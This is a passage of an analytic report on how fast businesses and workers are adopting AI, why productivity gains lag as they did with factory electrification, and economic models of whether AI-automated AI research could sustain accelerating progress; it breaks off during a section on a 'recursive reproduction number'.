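The BTOS wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new question referred to "Super Intelligence or SI", noted that this was formerly called AI, and included new examples, such as generative tools for marketing and coding. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new term, while "yes" answers slipped from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, however, the share saying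 yes rose from 27% to 28%, so the slip looks more like confusion over the name than a fall in use. In the next survey, the latest in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the "yes" rate was 25.0%.

### Did adoption stall in late 2025?

In November 2025 The Economist argued that companies' demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy". It estimated from Census data that the employment-weighted rate of AI use had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest firms. In a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, use of generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. In the Real-Time Population Survey, daily use at work barely rose, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025. Ramp's figure had also levelled off.

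The case was reasonable at the time because four sources agreed, but the evidence on daily use depends heavily on which months are compared. Allen reports that the same survey found 12% of workers using generative AI daily in November 2025, up 2.9 points from November 2024. That is growth of about a third, whereas comparing one August with the next suggests almost no change. Overall use at work also grew faster between August and November 2025 than in any earlier quarter of the survey.

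Census data for the following months seemed at first to support The Economist. In Kent Applied's record of the surveys, the national rate of AI use was 17.3% in mid-November and 17.5% in early February, but then rose to 19.8% in early April, 21.7% in late June and 24.6% in early October. Up to May, the Census Bureau found significant growth only among firms with at least 20 employees. By October, use had also risen among the smallest firms, and among firms with 250 or more employees it had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7%.

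Adoption may well have paused, but only for months. The Economist had allowed for a temporary pause, noting that the spread of computers through American homes slowed in the late 1980s before taking off in the 1990s. The recovery doesn't show that adoption has sped up, either. The pace has hardly changed when measured by the speed *b* of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, which must be about 0.56 to match the old series in the year to September 2025 and about 0.50 to match the new series from November 2025 to October 2026.

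The evidence from workers in 2026 is less consistent. The Real-Time Population Survey's rate rose to 45% in May, according to Exame's *Pesquisa do Fed mostra que uso de IA generativa no trabalho subiu* (2026), but was back at 40.5% in August. The rate also fell from 33% in August 2024 to 31% that November before recovering, so one low reading may be noise. The latest drop could also mean that most workers who find generative AI useful have already tried it, while their employers are still catching up.

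### Wide use, shallow use

The BTOS counts a firm as an AI user whether it has automated its whole accounts department or used a chatbot once to write a slogan. The supplement gives a better idea of how much firms use AI. It lists 15 business functions, and 57% of users apply AI in no more than three of them. The most common are sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two-thirds of users rely on AI only to help employees with tasks. Among those that have handed some tasks over to AI completely, 71% have done so with only a small number of tasks.

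Generative AI adoption among workers is also "widespread but shallow", according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which linked almost 14,000 workers' use of the technology to detailed occupations and tasks. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, according to Exame's *IA já chegou a 80% das ocupações nos EUA* (2026), but fewer than 3% of tasks have a usage rate above 50% among the people who perform them. Even for the leading tasks, such as preparing research reports, the rate is only about 60%.

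Use could deepen even if the number of users stopped growing. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more tasks than newer users did. Some of this difference probably comes from learning. But people who find many uses for a tool are also more likely to stick with it, so today's beginners may not come to use AI for as many tasks.

Hours of use are the most direct measure of the depth of adoption. By their own estimates, American workers spent 5.3% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2026. Since 40.5% of them used it, the average user spent about 13% of working time on it, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. Executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty reported less use in November 2025, with 35% using AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

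Spending on AI is harder to exaggerate than hours of use. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, matched AI payments through Ramp with staffing records for 21,559 American firms. They found that the firms spending most heavily on AI grew their workforces by about 10% after adopting it, while light spenders showed no significant change. Growing firms may have more money for AI, so the spending didn't necessarily cause the growth. But an adoption rate that counts all these firms equally hides the large difference between heavy and light spenders.

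Survey answers about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, depend even more on who is asked. In IBM's survey, 48% of AI chiefs said that agents start and carry out actions across their organisation's workflows. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports that 40% of the 3,500 business leaders surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte allowed AI to decide or act without human approval to some or a moderate extent. Among workers in small businesses, half use AI, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, but only 6% of those users, or about 3% of all the workers, automate workflows with minimal human involvement. The larger figures show that many big organisations let agents act somewhere, but not how much of the work agents do.

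### Other countries and earlier technologies

AI use among American firms is not exceptional by international standards. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that 20.3% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, and 52.1% of large firms. The BTOS gave 18% for American firms at the end of that year, and around 30% for those with 250 or more employees early in 2026. Survey design could account for much of the gap, because the BTOS asks about a two-week window, which lowers the American rate, and national surveys cover different kinds of firms. The OECD also found that 54.6% of firms used cloud computing, so AI is still far from being routine business software.

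AI appears to be spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Bick, Blandin and Deming compare it with the personal computer and the internet, and their tracker shows that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. AI took about three and a half years, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which implies that personal computers took more than ten.

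The comparison covers first use at work, which is unusually cheap for AI. Somebody had to buy each office computer, find room for it and train its user, whereas generative AI runs on computers and internet connections that offices already have, and is often free to try. In threshold models of diffusion, a low initial cost is enough to produce quick early adoption, even if redesigning the work remains as expensive as before. The comparison also counts a worker who consults a chatbot once a week the same as one who sits at a computer all day. A fairer test would compare the share of working hours that each technology took up at the same age. For generative AI, that share is still about 5%.

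## How long does it take for the use of AI to raise output?

A firm can buy an AI system in a day, but it usually has to reorganise its work before its output rises. Some researchers expect these changes to take decades, as they did with electricity. Others think AI will shorten the delay by doing much of the reorganising itself.

An insurer that wants to handle claims faster can have its clerks start drafting letters with a chatbot right away. If letters take up 5% of their time and AI halves that, the clerks can handle at most 2.6% more claims. To have AI settle claims, the insurer must put its records into a form the system can read, decide which claims a person still has to check, and train staff to check them. It pays for this work before it gains anything from it.

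### The electrification of factories

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to Slate's *The Shock of the New* (2007). New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until the 1920s.

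The economic historian Paul David, who compared the electric dynamo with the computer in 1990, attributed the delay to old factories that still worked and were therefore unprofitable to replace. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes how owners at first swapped the steam engine for an electric power source and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1920s factories began to adopt "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around a shaft.

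The new layout mattered more than the saving in energy. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) concludes that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery but, more importantly, let industry get more output from the same capital and labour. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of this surge and contrast the American experience with Britain's. The length of the delay therefore depends on more than the technology itself.

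If David is right, the delay depended largely on how long the old factories remained worth keeping. A company building a new factory anyway could design it for electric motors from the start. Old software and established procedures may delay the gains from AI in the same way, so new firms and new projects should gain first.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make the delay look longer than it is. Economists often measure total factor productivity, which is output divided by the combined input of labour and capital. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how a new technology can distort this measure when firms have to make investments that statisticians don't count.

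Suppose that 100 workers make 100 units a year. For one year, their firm moves ten of them to building data systems and training colleagues. The firm now makes 90 units with the same 100 workers, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But the new systems and skills are also valuable, and economists call them intangible capital. If they are worth ten units, the firm's true output hasn't fallen. The next year all 100 workers return to production and, with the help of the new systems, make 105 units. Measured productivity rises by 17%, which overstates the improvement because the statistics leave out the intangible capital the firm is now using. On a graph, the dip followed by a larger rise looks like a J.

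Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to research and development, software and computer hardware, and found the largest effect for software. Their corrected measure of American productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. They found a small but growing effect for AI.

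Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, looked for the same error in individual firms. They compared the change in productivity at firms that suddenly spent a lot on intangibles with the change at other firms. The usual measure understated productivity by about 3% over seven years, or about three years of normal growth. The error was largest in small and young firms.

The J-curve explains how AI could be valuable without raising measured productivity at first, but low measured productivity is not evidence that a gain is coming. A firm that wastes ten workers' time on a useless AI project also makes 90 units instead of 100, so we can't tell a good investment from a bad one until we see whether output later rises.

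### Losses and gains among American manufacturers

The best evidence of a J-curve for AI itself is in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025). They worked with the Census Bureau on surveys of AI use in 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of output, employment and investment. One dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms, and another covers individual plants.

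Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in an index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. To estimate the causal effect, McElheran and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect productivity only by changing how much AI a plant uses. This method gave an estimated productivity loss of about 44%. The larger estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on that factor, which was related to AI skills at the plant. McElheran and colleagues do not consider a loss of this size typical of digitally advanced businesses. The two estimates differ so much that the size of the loss is very uncertain.

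Much of the loss was real rather than an accounting error. Plants that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers, which suggests they were disrupting and rebuilding their production. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as routine reviews of performance. Steam-powered factories also had to give up something that still had value when they changed their established systems.

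Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Firms of all ages that used more AI added 0.8% to their workforces over four years, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These comparisons include only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that failed partly because of AI projects.

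McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play", but her evidence predates the spread of large language models. The factories used AI for tasks such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. The data don't record the year each business adopted AI, and they end in 2022, so they cannot show how long the dip lasted.

### What executives report

More recently, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of their firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years.

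Executives chose from five answers. Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain of more than 5% as 7.5%, a smaller gain as 2.5%, and losses in the same way. The average gain so far was 0.29%. Over the next three years, 25% of executives expected a small gain and 12% a large one, and the average expected gain was 1.4%. American executives expected 2.3% on average, British executives 1.9%, and German and Australian executives 0.9%.

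These averages depend on how the researchers converted the answers into percentages. If the firms expecting a large gain meant 15%, the overall forecast would rise from 1.4% to about 2.3%. Executives may also answer "no impact" when the effect is too small to notice. If AI had raised productivity by 0.5% at each of the firms reporting no effect, the average gain so far would be about 0.7% instead of 0.29%.

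Executives cannot observe how their firms would have done without AI, so even their estimates of its past effects are partly guesses. Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives they surveyed predict their firms' sales and employment a year ahead fairly accurately. This suggests they know their firms well, but it doesn't test whether they can isolate the effect of one technology over three years.

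The survey shows little sign of a dip. In all four countries, more executives reported a productivity gain than a loss. Generative AI may need less disruptive investment than industrial AI. But most firms use it for only a few tasks, so many may not have started the reorganisation that causes a dip.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Software is a good place to look for early gains, because AI is good at writing code and developers' tools record each step of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they are added to the product.

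He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company didn't reach its target until the tenth month, even though it didn't limit spending on AI tools. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces.

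AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By their main estimate, AI had raised a developer's output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used AI more. Other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption between 14% and 42%. These estimates may partly reflect productive developers choosing to use AI more, since the company didn't choose at random who would use it.

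Adopting AI raised output by 44% in software projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the electrification case, but the newer projects also used more modern programming tools.

Reviewing became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure misses many defects. The study also doesn't show whether the extra code earned money or served more customers. He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the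 company was unusually well placed to benefit.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of software development, closer to the customer, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

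| Output per developer | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3-fold |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and design. How much of a gain at one stage reaches the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, and above one if they replace each other easily. The estimate for code and human effort is 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing.

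If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, and *θ* is the elasticity of the next stage's output with respect to the material it receives. With *σ* at 0.25, *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. This is a milder version of the bottleneck rule because the limit disappears if AI also takes over the human work at the later stage.

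Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen in three of them and hardly at all in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

The release figures come from public projects, so they miss most software that companies write for their own use. They also exclude the majority of developers, who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI. Each release may contain more improvements than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain. The most important limitation for estimating the delay is that the main comparison follows developers for only 30 weeks after adoption, so it can't distinguish projects that will never reach users from projects that aren't finished yet.

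### Decades or years?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to last decades because organisations, safety requirements and regulation all slow the spread of AI. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, users have to establish that a system is safe before they rely on it. The essay cites a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A more capable model would still need trials and someone to take responsibility for its errors.

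Those who expect a shorter delay point out that AI needs much less new equipment than electric motors did. Pulito and colleagues report that about half of the Danish firms surveyed in 2024 already used generative AI. AI agents can also use existing software, so an agent that can read the same screens as a claims clerk could start work before the insurer replaces its old database.

The argument that AI can do the integration itself goes further, because it concerns the hidden investment that causes the J-curve. Most of that investment is skilled work, such as converting records, connecting programs and writing instructions. If AI did half of that work in the earlier example, the firm would have to move five workers instead of ten, and its measured productivity would dip by 5% instead of 10%. But AI can't do all of it, because managers still have to agree on who loses responsibilities, and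 regulators still have to approve where the law requires it.

The software company's experience gives some support to both sides. It rebuilt its reviewing process around AI within months, much faster than factory owners replaced their shafts and belts. But it did so partly by having people check less of the code, a risk it could take because developers can usually reverse a bad change, whereas a hospital can't reverse a wrong dose. Evidence from software may therefore show how fast firms can reorganise when mistakes are easy to reverse, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes do lasting harm.

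Newer tools have not yet clearly weakened the bottleneck between writing and releasing software. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in releases was 31% as large as the gain in commits, compared with about 25% for all three kinds of tool together. This share should have risen if AI were taking over more of the work after the code is written. But the difference is small, and a different group of developers used the later tools.

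Following the same developers for two or three years would be a better test. If their releases catch up with their commits, much of the present gap is a delay that AI users can overcome fairly quickly. If releases stay near 30% while the tools keep improving, the human stages are a lasting limit. Researchers could also test whether the gains in old code approach those in new code. That would suggest that AI can adapt existing systems, whereas a persistent difference would mean that much of the gain won't come until companies replace those systems.

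Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year. Productivity gains well above the expected 1.4% before the end of 2028 would favour a short delay, particularly if company accounts confirmed them. If nine in ten executives still reported no effect by then, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades. A gain of about 1.4% would fit either view, since it could be the start of a steep rise or part of a slow one. Hospitals and other heavily regulated employers would be a harder test of the case for a short delay. If they redesigned their work around AI within a few years and treated more patients or handled more cases without making more errors, the forecast of decades would be difficult to defend.

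## When would AI research done by AI sustain its own acceleration?

Unlike an insurer or a hospital, an AI developer that uses AI in its research produces better versions of the tool it works with. Its gains can therefore compound, but progress keeps speeding up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to work out how much help that would take.

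### The Jones model applied to AI

Most of them start from Charles Jones's 1995 model. Whitfill and colleagues used a version of it with experimental compute as the input to research. The broader version uses research effort, *R*, which combines people, AI labour and experimental compute. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is then

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *c* *R*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling research effort makes efficiency grow 52% faster. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows later growth by 29% unless research effort rises.

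While people do the research, efficiency can grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing too. In steady growth, the boost from extra effort (*λ* times its growth rate) equals the drag from ideas getting harder to find (*β* times the growth rate of efficiency), so efficiency grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort. This ratio is the return to research, *r*. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles.

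Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. Replacing *R* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. The table shows three cases in which *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

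| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 10.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12.9 months | 13.8 months | 13.9 years |

Self-sustaining acceleration can still be gradual. With *r* at 1.2, efficiency must rise a thousandfold before its doubling time falls to six months. The equation gives infinite efficiency after about 15 years, but *r* would have to fall below 1 before then, because there must be a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

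### Estimates of *r*

Progress speeds up when each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this threshold in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with AI systems that write research papers. At first, one system writes a paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if this pattern continued.

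Researchers estimate *r* by comparing the growth of efficiency in a field with the growth of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson collected estimates, mostly by Epoch AI, for several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
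| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

These estimates are rough. The estimate for computer vision ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing 28% annual growth in efficiency by about 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson warn readers not to rely on it. Davidson earlier estimated *r* at about 7 for computing hardware, so a value above 1 would not be unusual.

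Eth and Davidson's best guess is that *r* for AI software lies between about 1 and 4. To get this range, they adjust the estimates upwards, perhaps by a factor of two for methods that improve a model after its main training, and perhaps by another two for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed, because all the historical progress happened while researchers' computing power for experiments was growing. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range allows for acceleration that either sustains itself or fades.

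Data on language models have not settled the matter either. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that their estimates for three areas of AI fell on both sides of 1. They say the available measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives Ho and Whitfill's result for language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Most of these studies measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one.

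The pace would depend on the starting speed as well as on *r*. Eth and Davidson suggest that a sudden abundance of AI researchers might first cut the doubling time of efficiency to a month or two. If it started at one month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fourth would take about a week. These calculations leave out duplicated work (*λ* = 1), so the doubling time changes faster than in the first table.

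### A condition for partly automated research

AI does not yet do all AI research, so an *r* above 1 would not show that progress is sustaining itself today. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partly automated research. They follow a gain in efficiency around the loop: it makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency again. Acceleration sustains itself if

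return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

If AI did all the research on fixed chips, as in the simple model above, doubling efficiency would double research effort. The last two terms would then multiply to 1, so the condition would be that *r* exceeds 1. When people do much of the work, the same efficiency gain adds less to research effort, so *r* has to be higher.

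Cunningham and colleagues fill in the terms as follows.

| Term | How they estimate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth rate of efficiency divided by growth rate of research effort | 1 |
| Response of research effort to capability | Rise in effort per ECI point | Unknown |
| Response of capability to efficiency | ECI points gained each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold | 6.5 |

The return to research is 1 on the assumption that efficiency and research effort both grow 3-fold a year. The efficiency figure is Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. The effort figure is based on staff numbers, which have grown 2-fold to 3-fold a year at leading developers, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has grown slightly faster. The value of 6.5 comes from the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute, on the assumption that doubling efficiency helps as much as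 doubling compute. Doubling either would add about 4.5 ECI points.

With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to this threshold by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude had raised their output about 4-fold. A 4-fold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), which is below the threshold. At 15% per point, research effort would have risen almost 12-fold.

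### How firm is the verdict?

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the case where it grows 3-fold a year, although they also list Ho's newer estimate of 10-fold. The table shows what their formula gives when efficiency grows faster and research effort still grows 3-fold a year.

| Growth in efficiency a year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points |
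|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 11.7-fold |
| 5-fold | 1.5 | 11% | 5.4-fold |
| 7-fold | 1.8 | 9% | 4.0-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

If growth is 10-fold, the threshold falls to about 7%. The same 9% per point exceeds that, so AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. The conclusion changes at about 7-fold growth, which is well within the range of published estimates.

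However, the 10-fold estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, a response of 6.5 would raise the best ECI score by about 25 points a year. The best score has risen by only about 15 points a year since April 2024. Lowering the response to match would raise the threshold back to about 12%, and the condition would fail again. The estimates do fit if training compute hardly grew, as Ho believes was the case in 2025, because 10-fold growth in efficiency alone would add 15 points a year.

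The 4-fold uplift is weaker evidence than either growth rate. It comes from a survey in which staff judged their own output, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point lead is Opus 4.8's. More importantly, making people more productive raises research effort by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a 4-fold uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, which is below the threshold even with 10-fold growth in efficiency.

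However, the 9% per point is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have helped much more than earlier ones. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole 4-fold gain, each of the last eight would have added 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also describe a method that does not depend on surveys. According to older estimates, one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more AI labour. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, total effort rises by this gain multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. With 3-fold growth in efficiency, that share would have to exceed about half even if a point is worth 30%, and no share is large enough if a point is worth only 15%. With 10-fold growth,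 the required share falls to between a quarter and a half.

No company publishes this share, but it may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth would make AI's help more important, but it also counts as extra research effort. If effort grew 5-fold a year while efficiency grew 3-fold, the return to research would fall to 0.7 and the threshold would rise to 23%.

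### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The three-term condition treats capability as a single quantity. In a more detailed version by Cunningham and colleagues, only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms are part of the feedback loop. Efficiency could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities improved at their usual pace.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if efficiency gains keep improving them. Suppose that each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%, but the doubling adds 19% less to broad capability than the one before. Broad capability will then grow about 7% more slowly with each doubling, even though algorithms improve faster. This might happen if larger and more efficient models became very good at optimising code but lacked the data to learn other kinds of work.

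Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. But a system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help with broad capabilities.

The loop can also satisfy the condition only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. One cause is a low ceiling on whatever AI is improving. For example, if a chip does useful calculations half of the time, better programs for controlling it can at most double its output, however good AI becomes at writing them. Better training methods have produced much larger gains and may continue to do so. The other cause is the bottleneck that forms when AI improves only some of the algorithms in a training run.

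A rapid rise in efficiency over several months could therefore be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI helps improve. They expect larger boosts where testing a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones where it takes many, such as designing a new type of model. Gains only in areas where testing takes few resources would be weaker evidence of lasting acceleration.

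### Better AI researchers or more of them

Tadepalli objects to how the Jones model adds up research effort. In that model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

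Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency here means how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In the model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, people remain a bottleneck on the tasks it can't do. When extra work on one task can't replace work on another, AI that covers half of the tasks can at most double research output. With the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli assumes (0.61), the limit rises to about 6-fold, or to about 370-fold if AI covers 90% of the tasks.

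If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, it can take on more tasks, but a fixed stock of chips must be divided among them. The number of AI systems doing research doesn't grow, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is its growth rate divided by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software, because hardware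 is fixed in the model.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return for capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each using a different combination of plausible inputs. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges reflect published evidence that is often old or indirect. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli considers it the more likely obstacle. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

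The efficiency result is fragile because the four studies it combines disagree widely. Their lowest growth rate would give a return of 0.1 and their highest 1.4. The lowest rate counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be a small part of the total.

The capability result rests on stronger assumptions, even though it looks safer. Tadepalli used only 15 METR tasks, each taking people more than four hours, to estimate how work is spread across long tasks. Including tasks of more than one hour would lower the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. Length may also be a poor guide to which tasks AI can take over. Choosing what to investigate next might take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be among the last things that AI learns to do well. A longer time horizon would then be weak evidence of how much human work remains.

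The two findings are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop has been recently, while Tadepalli worked out whether recent trends would eventually make progress speed up if they continued. Research could therefore fail the three-term condition today and still be on a path to meeting it. But Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute and the possibility that AI automates every research task.

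### How sharing between developers changes the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a "recursive reproduction number". It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many people each infected person infects. For AI research it is

(gain in research productivity × share of the gain that survives) / increase in difficulty

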